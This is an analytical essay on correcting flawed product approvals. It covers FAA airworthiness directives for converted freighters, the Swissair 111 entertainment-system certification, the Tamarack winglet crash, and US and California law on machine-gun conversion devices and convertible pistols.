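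The FAA replied that the five reports were only examples. It chose them, from a list of 87 severe encounters that injured people, because the operators had reported how strong the gusts were. Operators did not have to obtain that figure, and they had to report turbulence only if it injured someone or caused damage that they detected, so the number of extreme gusts was unknown.

FedEx had also left out gusts weaker than the threshold, a more serious flaw because these floors, unlike sound ones, might not survive them. By the FAA's margins, a floor carrying 8,000-pound containers had only about 55 to 70 percent of the strength it needed for the design gust, even before adding the 1.5 reserve. Gusts that would break it were therefore more common than the ones FedEx had counted.

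The FAA was right about this, although its answer to FedEx did not include its own estimate of the chance of losing an aircraft. The agency said that an aircraft meets a large gust about once in its lifetime, that the floors could fail in smaller gusts, and that the risk was unacceptable. The head of its aircraft certification service had told a trade publication that the chance of a catastrophe in the next month was "infinitesimal", but he was explaining why the FAA had asked for public comments instead of issuing an emergency order. A risk that is tiny over a month can still be too large over the life of a fleet.

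The operators' best evidence was that none of the converted 727s had crashed. The FAA agreed with a commenter who attributed this to good fortune. Conversions began in 1983, but the fleet had less flying experience than that date suggests, because a third of the aircraft had been converted in the three years before the 1997 proposal and most made only two flights a day. The largest operator's containers averaged slightly more than 4,000 pounds, below the 4,500 pounds that the floor could apparently carry through a design gust with no safety margin, so a flight with average loads might have survived a gust that a fully loaded one would not. The floor might also have failed without warning, because its beams were made of an aluminium alloy that breaks at a stress only 10 percent above the one that bends it permanently.

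Boeing's comments carried more weight because it had designed the 727. It called the FAA's method conventional but thought some of the assumptions were more cautious than those it had originally used, such as giving no credit for cabin pressure, which stiffens the floor beams. The FAA answered that severe gusts also occur at low altitude, where the cabin may not be pressurised. Boeing also objected to the FAA's assumptions about how cargo is spread within a container, but the FAA said neither objection would change the result. The most persuasive evidence is that Boeing had found it necessary to strengthen the floor substantially on its own factory-built 727 freighter to carry the same payloads.

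### Relying on an approval

One operator complained that it had relied on the FAA's competence when it acquired its aircraft, because the FAA had approved the modifications. It said the error would now severely hurt small companies that had done nothing wrong. The FAA conceded that it would not have issued the STCs if it had known of the deficiencies, but said that it could not ignore an unsafe condition.

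Another commenter asked why nobody at the FAA had objected earlier, since the drawings plainly showed that the floor beams had no reinforcement. The FAA replied that an unmodified floor is not necessarily too weak, so the drawings alone did not prove a fault. It added that it decides how closely to check an applicant's compliance, so when designees approve the data, the office that issues the certificate may never see all the details.

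The first answer is fair, but it makes the missing calculation harder to excuse. Drawings that show an unchanged floor under a much heavier load raise the obvious question of whether the floor is strong enough, and the original file for FedEx's STC contained no stress analysis of the floor to answer it. A buyer could not have known this from the certificate, which looked the same whether an engineer had calculated the floor's strength or everyone had assumed it. The buyer also had no easy way to inspect the evidence behind the approval.

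The operators had also been careless about checking their loads. When FAA staff visited FedEx's flight line in Seattle in February 1997, they learned that the company did not measure where the weight lay within each container, although its loading manual set limits on its position. Comments from other companies suggested that such omissions were common.

### Correcting a fleet in service

Because the floors had never met the rules, the FAA could have suspended or revoked the 727 STCs, which could have grounded the aircraft immediately. It judged the disruption to commerce too great and instead issued airworthiness directives that let the freighters keep flying with less cargo.

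An operator can comply with such an order quickly. The 747 operators only had to insert a copy of the directive in the flight manual and the loading documents, and the FAA gave them 48 hours. The order applied regardless of who now owned the aircraft or the STC, which mattered because the certificates had changed hands. Hayes had originally developed the conversions for which FedEx and GATX/Airlog held the STCs. Because an aircraft's records show which STCs it carries, and it cannot legally fly in breach of a directive, the FAA could change the terms of an approval years after granting it.

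Strengthening floors takes longer than restricting loads. The FAA first proposed to let operators carry heavier loads for 120 days if they flew more slowly, kept the aircraft above a minimum weight and faced all containers the same way. In the final rules it extended this interim period to 28 months, by which time it expected every operator could strengthen its floors during scheduled heavy maintenance. The FAA acknowledged that the interim limits were less safe than full compliance and said it had weighed safety against cost, as it does whenever it sets interim requirements.

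A single repair might not suit the whole fleet. Workshops had installed the conversions differently, and many aircraft also had STCs that raised their permitted weights or added fuel tanks. The FAA found that nobody had studied whether those changes were compatible with the freighter conversion. Anyone designing a repair would have to show that it suited each aircraft.

The review found faults besides the floors. The cargo barriers did not meet the 9 g standard, as three of the four STC holders confirmed, and some cockpits lacked a proper warning light for an unsafe cargo door. The FAA left these faults for later directives. An FAA rule of December 2001 also addressed floor strength, this time in converted DC-8s, another old passenger jet. By then an industry task force was working with the agency on the analysis.

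### GATX/Airlog's repairs and lawsuits

To lift the restrictions on its ten 747s, GATX/Airlog needed the calculations that Hayes had not made. Its president, Rick Hatton, told Warwick, a reporter for the trade magazine *Flight International*, that the calculations required finite-element analysis, in which a computer model divides a structure into many small pieces and works out the forces in each. Only Boeing and Israel Aircraft Industries had models that the FAA had approved, and both competed with GATX/Airlog in converting 747s. The company went to Israel Aircraft Industries, which Hatton said left it "at the mercy of one of our competitors."

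Hatton accepted that his company had not substantiated the loads during design. He argued that the deficiency was theoretical, since the ten aircraft had flown 83,000 hours without structural problems. That record is weak evidence that the aircraft were strong enough. At the FAA's rate of one event above 2 g per 15,000 hours, the whole group would have met only five or six such events, and these were dangerous only if they coincided with a heavy load in the wrong place.

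The FAA rejected the company's repair kit, which was based on a quick analysis in December 1995. Norris reported in the same magazine that the FAA approved 12 service bulletins (instructions for modifying aircraft already in service) more than two years after the grounding. They covered the structure around the door, the floor beams and stiffening of the forward fuselage. In January 1999 the FAA accepted that a series of such bulletins could remove the limits altogether, and one aircraft had returned to service by March.

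Meanwhile, the owners of the freighters had sued GATX/Airlog, which in turn sued the government in 1998 for $8.3 million, claiming that the FAA had negligently approved the equivalent strength method. In *GATX/Airlog Co. v. United States*, the trial judge, Lasnik (1999), assumed for the sake of argument that the FAA had been negligent, but dismissed the case because American law generally bars damages claims against the government over decisions that involve discretion and policy. Lasnik reasoned that if the FAA had to pay whenever it accepted a less than exhaustive analysis, it would have to demand the most stringent method from every applicant, which would hold back new designs.

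McKeown and two other appeal judges upheld the dismissal in 2002. GATX/Airlog had compared the FAA's choice of method to using the wrong formula, but McKeown pointed out that the choice was a matter of judgement because the agency's own engineers had disagreed about it. She also warned that the FAA would be "paralyzed" if changing an earlier approval exposed it to damages. This argument is strong because an agency that has to pay for admitting an error has a reason not to look for one. The drawback is that an owner who relied on the approval can seek compensation only from private companies.

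GATX/Airlog settled with Evergreen International Airlines, which had sought around $160 million, and a jury awarded Kalitta Air $47.5 million plus interest for breach of contract and failure to disclose information, according to Norris. GATX, the parent company, took a $100 million charge and said it would appeal. Kalitta also sued Central Texas Airborne Systems for negligence over its two converted 747s. That case came three times before the Ninth Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court for the western states. In November 2013, almost 18 years after the directive, the court upheld a jury verdict against Kalitta.

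## Two fatal accidents involving aircraft modified under supplemental certificates

The FAA restricted the converted freighters before a weak floor caused a crash. Two other aircraft modified under STCs crashed, a Swissair airliner in 1998 and a small Cessna business jet in 2018. In both cases, investigators had to determine what part the modification had played.

Swissair Flight 111, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998 with 229 people on board. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the pilots noticed an odd smell about 53 minutes into the flight, then smoke, which they thought came from the air conditioning. They turned towards Halifax and began preparing to land, unaware that a fire was spreading above the ceiling. Less than 21 minutes after the first smell, the aircraft hit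 the sea off Nova Scotia, killing everyone on board. The wreckage included heat-damaged wires from an entertainment system that contractors had added to the aircraft a year earlier under STC ST00236LA-D.

### Who was responsible for the entertainment system

The system let passengers watch films on demand, shop and gamble on touch screens. Its supplier, Interactive Flight Technologies (IFT), came from the gaming machine business and offered to install it free in return for a share of the gambling revenue. The Canadian board (TSB) traces the project in supporting papers titled *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)*. Swissair turned IFT down in 1994 and 1995, after its maintenance company, SR Technics, judged the system underdeveloped and then objected to its weight and power use. Swissair's marketing department persisted, and in May 1996 the airline signed a letter of intent to equip 16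 MD-11s and five Boeing 747s.

IFT could build the equipment but had little expertise in fitting it to an airliner, so it hired another company, which hired a third:

| Organisation | Part in the project |
|---|---|
| IFT | Supplied the system; answered to Swissair for its design, certification and installation |
| Hollingsead International | Designed the connection to the aircraft and installed the system, under contract to IFT |
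| Santa Barbara Aerospace | Certified the change on the FAA's behalf and held the STC, under contract to Hollingsead |
| SR Technics | Monitored the installation work and released each aircraft to service |
| McDonnell Douglas | Supplied aircraft data on request |
| FAA, Los Angeles office | Accepted the certification plan and supervised Santa Barbara Aerospace |
| Swiss aviation authority | Accepted the American STC without a technical review of its own |

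Santa Barbara Aerospace was a designated alteration station, a type of designee that could issue STCs itself. The FAA expected such stations to be in charge of the projects they certified, but Santa Barbara Aerospace worked for the installer, Hollingsead, and relied largely on its reputation and paperwork. IFT had promised Swissair a certified system, but it was two contracts away from Santa Barbara Aerospace and could not check either company's work.

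The contract between IFT and Hollingsead left it to the airline to define how the system would connect to the aircraft's power, which was a critical decision. Swissair's specification did not mention the subject, and the TSB found no record that anyone had specifically asked Swissair about it.

In July 1996 SR Technics asked McDonnell Douglas, which knew the aircraft's electrical design best, for data that Hollingsead needed, and the manufacturer sent them. According to the TSB's *Companies and agencies involved in the in-flight entertainment network project (IFEN)*, nobody asked McDonnell Douglas to review the entertainment system's design or to state that it had no technical objection, and no regulation required either step for this project. Its engineers were well placed to recognise the mistake in the system because it concerned the company's own emergency procedure. However, a manufacturer's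 statement of no technical objection is not a second certification, and its value depends on what the manufacturer examines.

### A system that stayed on when the pilots turned the cabin off

An airliner distributes electricity through buses, shared supply lines that each feed a group of equipment. On the MD-11, McDonnell Douglas put non-essential cabin equipment on eight cabin buses, which the pilots could disconnect with a single switch. Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin began with that switch. If the smoke then cleared, the pilots could suspect something in the cabin. Otherwise they could look elsewhere.

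Hollingsead first planned to power the entertainment system from the cabin buses, and wrote in an early draft of its electrical analysis that crews disconnect those buses in an emergency. But the buses could not supply enough power for all 257 seats, so Hollingsead moved four of the six power supplies to a main bus that the cabin switch did not control. It did not consider how this would affect the emergency procedure.

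After that change, a crew that turned off the cabin switch would reasonably have believed the entertainment system was off when it was still running. The pilots had no instructions to the contrary. In the TSB's view, either a relay that shut the system down along with the cabin buses or an approved flight manual supplement explaining how to shut it down separately would have solved the problem.

SR Technics' 1996 specification called for a lockable on/off switch in the cabin. IFT never installed it, preferring to control the system through software, and its contract imposed financial penalties whenever passengers could not use the system. In September 1996 Santa Barbara Aerospace was concerned that the missing switch might cause certification problems, but the TSB found no sign that the company pursued the matter.

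Swissair's flight operations staff insisted on a way to turn the system off from the cockpit. Hollingsead responded with a circuit breaker that pilots could pull to disable the output of the power supplies. Crews also had to use this breaker to restart the system, which often froze. Swissair recorded 17,052 faults and maintenance entries for the system across its fleet before deactivating it on 28 October 1998, according to the TSB. Of the 620 entries for the accident aircraft, 412 were restarts. The companies had agreed by early 1998 to add a proper master switch, but had not finished the work when Flight 111 crashed.

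By then the reason for moving the system off the cabin buses had also weakened. Gambling had brought in less money than expected, and IFT and Swissair had limited the system to first and business class, which had 61 seats on the accident aircraft. Nobody revised the electrical analysis to reflect the change. The TSB found that one of the four power supplies on the main bus was live but fed nothing.

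### How "non-essential" shaped the review

Santa Barbara Aerospace sent its certification plan to the FAA in August 1996, before Hollingsead had finished any version of the electrical analysis. The plan called the entertainment system "non-essential, non-required" and stated that the system would not change the pilots' panels or significantly increase their workload. Part of the plan described a telephone installation instead, and neither the company nor the FAA noticed.

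The FAA's reviewers added requirements for flammability tests and for a further test, using a bowling ball, of how badly the new tray tables might injure a passenger's head. These were sensible requests about the parts passengers would touch, but the plan gave the reviewers little reason to ask about the cockpit.

Santa Barbara Aerospace issued the STC on 19 November 1996, three months after applying. The electrical analysis was unfinished, but this was less of a concern because the STC at first covered only wiring and mounts on one aircraft, with nothing connected to power. In January 1997 the company approved the first working version. The drawings now put circuit breakers in the cockpit, contrary to the plan, but the company did not amend the plan or tell the FAA, which relied on the company to report such changes.

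The FAA reserves judgements about operations, including pilot workload, for its own Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose staff have airline experience. The group read Santa Barbara Aerospace's statement that the system would not affect workload and agreed with it. The TSB called this a de facto delegation of the judgement to the company and thought the "non-essential" label had made the reviewers less vigilant.

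The label was accurate in that an aircraft can fly without films. The rule on system safety, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards, encouraged reviewers to look no further. An analysis under it tended to start with the effects of the system failing, and it ended there if those effects were minor, as they usually are for entertainment equipment. But the danger here came from a system that kept working when the pilots needed it off. The installers tested it for electronic interference and for the effects of its failure, and neither test could reveal this problem.

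The FAA had earlier reason to examine Santa Barbara Aerospace more closely. In March 1996 its engineers audited 19 STCs the company had issued and recorded a non-compliance or an observation on every one, according to the TSB. The engineers considered none of these a particular threat to safety. One observation concerned missing paperwork for a flight test of an in-flight telephone. The company replied that typical "non-essential" electronics do not affect the operation of the aircraft, and in May 1997 the FAA accepted its replies and closed the audit. Auditing paperwork can reveal carelessness about procedure, but it is a poor way to find out whether a designee understands a particular aircraft.

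### Two FAA reviews and a ban

Six weeks after the crash, four FAA specialists met staff of Santa Barbara Aerospace to review the STC's technical data. Canadian investigators had asked which electrical bus powered the entertainment system and, if it was not a cabin bus, why not. After a review of about four hours, the specialists wrongly answered that it was a cabin bus. The TSB recounts that they therefore concluded that the STC complied with the rules. The FAA corrected the error in a report of 6 November 1998.

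Three days later a larger team, led from the FAA's Seattle office, began a special certification review, an inquiry into whether an existing approval was sound. The review lasted until the end of January 1999 and covered both the design and the FAA's supervision of Santa Barbara Aerospace. The team identified two concerns about electrical power. The cabin switch did not disconnect the system, contrary to the logic of the MD-11's design, and the crew could remove its power directly only by pulling circuit breakers. A rotary switch used later in the smoke procedure would also have cut the power, but pilots would have expected the cabin switch to do it.

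*Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model MD-11 Series Airplanes* (1999), which took effect that October, banned installation of the system under the STC. By then Santa Barbara Aerospace had surrendered the certificate, and no aircraft on the US register had the system. The FAA explained that it still needed the order because its approval of the data remained in place after the surrender, and a future operator might rely on it.

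The FAA then examined about 180 other entertainment systems approved under STCs between 1992 and 2000. The TSB reports that roughly one in ten had the same kind of fault, where pilots could not cut the power without also interfering with essential systems. Several designees and FAA offices had approved the faulty systems, so a single careless company was unlikely to be the cause.

For one group of Boeing 767s, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 767-300 Series Airplanes* (2001) proposed a master switch and revised manuals, estimated the modification would cost only $5,140 per aircraft, and gave operators 18 months to comply. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Hazards in the Cabin* (2001), a trade-press column, complained that the installers' own bulletins had recommended 12 months. It also scoffed at the FAA's insistence that these directives had nothing to do with Swissair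 111. The columnist and the FAA both had a point, because the crash prompted the inquiry that led to the directives, but the directives did not rest on any finding about its cause.

In 2001, the FAA also told applicants to specify exactly where new wiring would run. Some had only referred installers to standard industry practice, which left the route up to them. On Swissair's MD-11s, the TSB found that the conduit used for one added wire varied, although the instructions specified which to use.

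### What the Canadian investigators concluded about the fire

The TSB reached one conclusion about how the system drew its power and a different one about the condition of its cables.

The TSB established no link between the power arrangement and the start or spread of the fire. The pilots turned off the cabin switch just over 13 minutes after the first smell, when the fire was already well developed. The TSB still called the arrangement a latent unsafe condition, meaning a defect that becomes dangerous only in certain circumstances.

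The cables are more closely connected to the accident. Investigators recovered 20 pieces of wire and cable damaged by arcing, in which current jumps across a gap and produces intense heat. Eight came from the entertainment system. The fire burning through the insulation could explain most of the arcs on those eight, but it could not explain one arc above the right side of the cockpit ceiling, near the rear wall. Separate evidence about airflow, smoke and fire damage suggested that the fire had begun in that area.

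In its *Conclusions* (2022), the TSB judged that the fire most likely started from a wire arcing and that this arc was likely associated with the start. It could not determine whether this arc was the "lead event" or whether another wire had arced first. The TSB therefore neither cleared the entertainment system nor found that it had caused the fire. Swissinfo later overstated the finding, reporting that investigators had concluded that a spark from the system caused the fire. Aviation Week's *Swissair 111 Probe Ends; Safety Benefits Just Beginning* more accurately reported that the TSB "stopped short" of blaming the system's wiring.

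The first cause the TSB listed was the flammable material around the wires. Insulation blankets in the MD-11 were covered with metallised plastic film that an arc could readily ignite, and the certification standards allowed it. The circuit breakers, of a type common throughout the industry, could not detect every kind of arc, and two of the entertainment cables arced without tripping theirs. If the suspect arc did start the fire, a third party's cable ignited a material that the original manufacturer had chosen and the FAA had accepted. A review of only the new parts could not have uncovered the problem with the insulation. An examination of everything near the new cables might have, but only if somebody had already recognised that the approved material was dangerous.

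### The Citation with active winglets

The Cessna Citation N525EG crashed on 30 November 2018, minutes after leaving Jeffersonville, Indiana, for Chicago, killing the pilot and both passengers. Tamarack Aerospace had designed the aircraft's winglets, upturned wing-tip extensions that reduce drag, and sold them under an STC. Winglets also increase the bending load on a wing, so a modifier may have to reinforce it. Tamarack avoided most of that reinforcement by adding a small movable surface near each wing tip. When sensors detected a gust or sharp manoeuvre, a computer moved both surfaces together to reduce lift at the tips. If only one moved, the wings would produce unequal lift and the aircraft would start to roll.

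EASA issued an emergency directive in April 2019, after reports of other flights on which the system appeared to have malfunctioned and some pilots had struggled to regain control. The directive let the aircraft keep flying under restrictions, with the system off and the surfaces held in place. In May, the FAA prohibited flights until owners had made an approved modification. Tamarack filed for bankruptcy protection in June.

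The two agencies accepted Tamarack's solution in July. It included work on the control units and the addition of strips along the trailing edges of the movable surfaces. With the strips, the airflow would push a surface back towards neutral if it lost power. The changes made a one-sided failure both less likely and less dangerous, and they let owners keep the winglets.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, published its final report on N525EG in 2021. The board attributed the crash to the left surface deploying without the right one, for reasons it could not determine, and to a roll from which the pilot could not recover. Tamarack rejected this finding, maintained that its system had been working properly, and said it would ask the NTSB to reconsider.

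Tamarack's objection deserves weight because the NTSB named a malfunction without finding the fault that caused it. The directives do not settle the dispute, since a regulator can order a correction for an unsafe condition without proving that it caused an earlier crash. But a one-sided deployment did occur on another modified Citation in April 2019. British investigators traced the resulting violent roll to an electrical fault in the system, and the pilot recovered. The incident shows that the failure could happen and was not necessarily fatal, but it does not establish what happened over Indiana.

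Reviewers needed to ask different questions about the two systems. The obvious danger with the winglets was failure, so it made sense to begin the analysis with the consequences of a failure, even if the answer was hard to get right. The same kind of analysis found no problem with the Swissair system because nobody asked how it behaved when it was working normally but the rest of the aircraft was in trouble.

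The regulators' options after each accident also depended on the modifier. Tamarack still held its design data and had a business to save, so it produced a correction that returned its customers' aircraft to service within months. Santa Barbara Aerospace gave up its certificate, and when the FAA banned the Swissair system a year after the crash, nobody had developed a corrected version for it to approve.

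## Firearms: banning the conversion part, or the pistol that is easy to convert

Aviation law lets someone other than the manufacturer get a major change approved, but American firearms law gives private citizens no such route for a conversion device, a part that makes a semi-automatic gun (one shot per trigger pull) fire continuously. Better engineering would not help an applicant, because Congress objects to continuous fire itself. The difficulty is almost entirely in finding or preventing conversions that nobody will submit for review.

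Federal law treats the conversion device itself as a machine gun, so having one is a crime even without a gun to put it in. California and a few other states have also banned sales of pistols that are easy to convert, which pushes the original maker to change the design.

### The part counts as the weapon

Under 26 U.S.C. 5845(b), a machine gun is any weapon that shoots, is designed to shoot, or can readily be restored to shoot more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The definition also covers the frame of such a weapon, any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun, and any set of parts that can be assembled into one. California's Penal Code defines the term the same way, according to *Firearms* (2025), a California Senate Committee on Public Safety staff analysis of the state's bill on convertible pistols.

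A second provision, 18 U.S.C. 922(o), has barred civilians since 1986 from possessing or transferring machine guns, except those lawfully owned before the ban took effect. Together, the two provisions mean that a prosecutor need not show that the accused ever fitted the device to a gun. This rule is simpler than aviation law because the FAA has to assess whether a particular cargo door is safe, while a conversion device has no lawful civilian purpose that would justify such an assessment.

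The words "solely and exclusively" keep the rule from covering ordinary parts that someone could misuse, so banning a conversion part works best when the part has only one use.

The ban has not kept the devices out of circulation. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) took 5,454 of them into custody between 2017 and 2021, compared with 814 in the previous five years. The number of converted pistols that police across the country recovered from crimes rose by 784 percent between 2019 and 2023, according to federal data cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026). Some of that growth may come from officers learning to recognise the devices, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

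The devices are small and reach buyers by routes that are difficult to police, including online marketplaces. WBOC's *Delaware sues Glock over handguns that can be converted into machine guns* reports that the state's October 2026 lawsuit mentions a man charged after authorities found a gun converted with a device ordered from China, and a 17-year-old whose home contained a 3D-printed device.

California has extended liability to the instructions for making conversion devices. The California Department of Justice's *New Laws Related to Ghost Guns* (2025) explains that a separate law, AB 1263, applies from January 2026 to anyone who knowingly distributes digital files for making machine guns or conversion devices to unlicensed people in the state. People harmed by a violation can now sue, as public lawyers already could. Courts will presume a violation if someone runs a website that offers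 such files and encourages visitors to upload or use them, though the operator can try to rebut the presumption.

The federal ban also faces a constitutional challenge. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a gun law that regulates conduct protected by the Second Amendment must be consistent with the nation's historical tradition of firearm regulation. The Senate committee's staff cited two federal trial courts that have since ruled against section 922(o) on this basis. One of the rulings came in a prosecution that included a charge over a Glock switch, a device that converts Glock pistols. Other courts have upheld the ban.

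### Where the federal definition stops

A ban applies only to what fits its legal definition, as ATF found with bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire at close to the rate of a machine gun. ATF had told makers for years that bump stocks were legal. It changed its position after a gunman used them to kill dozens of people at a concert in Las Vegas in 2017, and its new rule gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them.

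The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* in June 2024. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun under the statute, however fast it fires, because it still fires only one shot for each function of the trigger. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the shooter pulls the trigger once and the rifle keeps firing, which is what Congress meant to prohibit. The Court based its decision on the wording of the statute, not the Second Amendment, so Congress could still ban bump stocks by amending the definition of a machine gun.

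The FAA similarly reversed itself over the converted 747s, and its reversal survived because Congress lets the agency act whenever it finds an unsafe condition, even in something it has approved. ATF had to show that bump stocks fitted a statutory definition written decades earlier, and evidence of how dangerous they were could not establish that.

Forced-reset triggers, which also let a shooter fire much faster, raised the same question. ATF classified some of them as machine guns, and the government sued a company that sold them, Rare Breed Triggers. A federal judge in New York sided with the government in 2023, but a federal judge in Texas ruled against it in July 2024, relying on *Cargill*.

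The Justice Department settled with Rare Breed in May 2025, dropping its case and agreeing to return triggers it had seized. The company promised not to develop a version for pistols and to enforce its patents against copies that might endanger the public. The patent term is unusual because it requires a private firm to police the market for a part that the government had tried to ban. The settlement is not a court ruling on the definition, and Congress has not changed the wording.

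States can write broader definitions. California prohibits any device built to increase a semi-automatic gun's rate of fire when attached, so it doesn't matter how often the trigger functions. Colorado has banned "rapid-fire devices", including forced-reset triggers. In November 2026 a federal judge threw out the claim that the Colorado ban violates the Second Amendment (Konieczny, 2026, *Colo. Judge Docks Challenge To Semiauto Gun Purchase Law*).

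A broader definition also affects more sympathetic users, a difficulty that doesn't arise when a part's only function is to make a machine gun. Israel Del Toro, one of the people suing Colorado, is an Air Force veteran who lost a hand and most of the fingers on the other to a bomb in Afghanistan. He relies on a forced-reset trigger to shoot, according to Webb in *Judge denies preliminary injunction to block gun control law*.

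### A 1982 precedent for regulating the base product

The second strategy is older than the recent state laws. In 1982 ATF ruled that certain pistols and carbines sold as semi-automatics were machine guns, although they fired only one shot per trigger pull when they left the factory. It reasoned that a weapon is "designed to shoot" automatically if its features allow automatic fire after a simple change to its existing parts. The ruling effectively ended civilian sales of those designs, and makers brought out versions that were harder to convert.

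ATF applied the ruling only to guns made from then on, so two identical pistols could have a different legal status depending on when they were made. This spared existing owners but left the older guns in private hands.

The reasoning fits Glock pistols less well, because they become automatic only when somebody adds a new part. Under California law, any weapon that ATF has deemed readily convertible is a machine gun, so a federal finding against Glocks would have made them illegal in the state without new legislation. California's legislators acted without waiting for such a finding.

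### California's convertible-pistol law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 1127 on 10 October 2025 (Plural Policy, 2025). From 1 July 2026, it forbids licensed dealers to sell or transfer a "machinegun-convertible pistol". The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) sets out the definition. It covers a semi-automatic pistol if the trigger mechanism has a particular feature, named in the statute, and someone can readily convert the pistol by hand or with common household tools, just by attaching a conversion device, without further engineering or machining. The definition expressly excludes pistols with other kinds of mechanism.

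The legislators also specified that a small piece of polymer moulded into the frame does not count as preventing ready conversion. This stops makers from complying through a token change, but it writes an engineering judgement into the statute. A test of how well a pistol resists conversion would have let makers find their own solution and prove that it worked.

A dealer can be fined up to $1,000 for a first violation and up to $5,000 for a second, with possible loss of the dealer's licence. A third violation is a misdemeanour, and the state must then revoke the licence. Police forces and the military are exempt. The enacted text, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 27595*, also allows sales to individual police officers who may carry a gun on duty.

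Although the aim is to change what manufacturers design, the penalties fall on shops. Dealers already hold licences and report their sales to the state, so officials know where to look. The state's justice department expected to spend $40,000 or less on the law, including overtime to train 22 field staff to recognise the pistols. This is very cheap compared with searching for millions of possible buyers of a part that fits in a pocket. (The courts and county jails may face larger costs, which legislative staff could not estimate.)

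The same law regulates makers more directly through California's Firearm Industry Responsibility Act of 2022, which requires gun companies to adopt "reasonable controls" over their products. These must now include reasonable steps to prevent people from installing and using conversion devices. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2025), a court will presume that a company has failed in this duty if its conduct created a foreseeable risk of the harm and reasonable controls could have prevented or substantially reduced it. The company must then prove that it had such controls. The attorney general, city and county lawyers, and injured people can all sue.

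### A shortcut for redesigned pistols

Without a special provision, AB 1127 might have made it impossible for Glock to comply and keep selling. California keeps a roster of handguns that dealers may sell. It works somewhat like a type certificate, since a laboratory tests a model before the state approves it. Newly listed pistols need a device that shows whether the chamber is loaded and another that prevents firing when the magazine is out. Older models on the roster are exempt because their makers submitted them before these requirements began. Redesigning an older model could make it a new one, which would have to meet the newer requirements.

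AB 1127 therefore lets a maker submit an altered version under the old rules if it meets four conditions:

- The original was on the roster on 1 January 2026.
- The original was exempt from the two newer requirements because of its date.
- The maker has changed only the features that made the pistol convertible.
- An independent certified laboratory receives the altered pistol before 1 January 2027.

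The FAA's changed product rule makes a similar allowance for limited changes, but California's is stricter about what else may change and allows no discretion. A newer model with several unrelated improvements would not qualify in California, even if it were safer in other respects.

Under a 2020 law, the state removes three older pistols from the roster for each new one it adds. The altered pistol also takes the original's place in the order of removal, so a maker cannot use the redesign to gain extra time on the market.

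### Glock's new models and the lawsuits against it

In the month that Newsom signed AB 1127, Glock announced that it would stop making many of its models and introduce a replacement "V" series. The company said this would streamline its range, but the new pistols also had internal changes that observers thought were meant to make conversion harder.

By then several governments were already suing Glock. Chicago sued first, in 2024, followed by Minnesota and New Jersey that December and by Maryland and the city of Baltimore in February 2025. Delaware joined them on 22 October 2026. The state alleges that Glock knew about the problem for years and could have redesigned its pistols, and that a converted pistol can fire up to 1,200 rounds a minute and is hard to control. It wants the court to stop Glock from distributing easily converted pistols for sale to civilians in Delaware, make the company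 surrender profits, and order it to deal with the harm at its own expense. The state concedes that Glock has introduced newer designs and moved away from some older ones, but calls those changes inadequate, partly because they don't affect guns already sold.

Claims of this kind are limited by a 2005 federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which generally shields gun makers and sellers from liability when someone else misuses their products. An exception allows a suit if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Breaking a state duty such as California's "reasonable controls" may therefore allow a plaintiff to sue despite the federal law. Aircraft modifiers have no comparable protection, which is one reason the owners of the converted 747 freighters could sue the firms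 that had sold them the work.

### Can the maker remove the hazard cheaply?

The best evidence for AB 1127 is that other makers' pistols are not easy to convert. Assemblymembers Jesse Gabriel and Catherine Stefani, who wrote the bill, call easy conversion a design flaw that most handguns lack. If they are right, a pistol can be reliable and popular without being easy to convert, and the only question is how much it would cost Glock to change. The Senate committee's analysis gives no figure. Glock's decision to replace much of its range suggests that it could afford a change, although it may have had other reasons. Whether the new design works well enough is a separate question.

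People disagreed about this even before the V series. Gun Owners of California, which opposed the bill, told legislators in 2025 that modern Glocks were already incompatible with the devices and that California's roster was keeping them out of the state. The clause on moulded polymer shows that legislators did not trust at least one kind of fix. An independent test of conversion would settle this better than either side's claims and be more useful to a maker than a list of features.

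A second argument for the design duty is that it does not rely on criminals obeying the law. Someone willing to own an illegal device will not be put off by another prohibition, but he cannot easily use the device if it does not fit the pistol. This holds only for new pistols, and the old ones remain in circulation. The Senate committee's staff noted that the bill then before the committee still let private owners sell convertible pistols to each other through a dealer. They thought people might stock up before the ban and resell at a profit, though a state limit of one gun purchase a month would slow them down. The benefits therefore arrive slowly, as older guns wear out or leave the market.

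### Do lawful owners pay for other people's crimes?

Opponents reply that the burden falls on the wrong people. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, argues that states should prosecute criminals who convert guns and leave other buyers alone. The Western Journal's *'Instead of Enforcing the Law'* supports this argument with a count by the Crime Prevention Research Center, which found 40 murders in 17 attacks involving illegally modified Glocks and described such murders as rarer than deaths from lightning.

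The Center says its search may have missed some killings. The count also leaves out people who were wounded, and a total of past deaths is a poor measure of a problem that is growing quickly. Supporters usually cite a 2022 gun battle in Sacramento in which six people died and twelve were injured. One of the guns was a converted Glock, and police collected more than 110 shell casings. Several people may have been shooting, so the converted pistol may not have caused every death. The evidence supports the claims that converted pistols are a small part of American gun violence and that they can make a single attack much worse.

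Lawful buyers lose very little if a redesigned pistol reaches the shops. Otherwise the law amounts to a ban on one brand, as the Senate committee's staff expected. They counted 54 Glock models on the roster, all of which would become unavailable, and asked whether removing one maker's pistols was a suitably narrow response to their misuse. Later amendments added the shortcut for redesigned pistols, which is the strongest answer to that question, but it works only if Glock uses it and the laboratories approve the result.

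### Could almost any pistol be called convertible?

Gun Owners of California also argues that nearly every semi-automatic pistol could in theory count as convertible. The federal government made a related argument when it sued California, according to CALÓ News. It said a state surely cannot outlaw shotguns because someone could turn an ordinary one into an illegal sawn-off.

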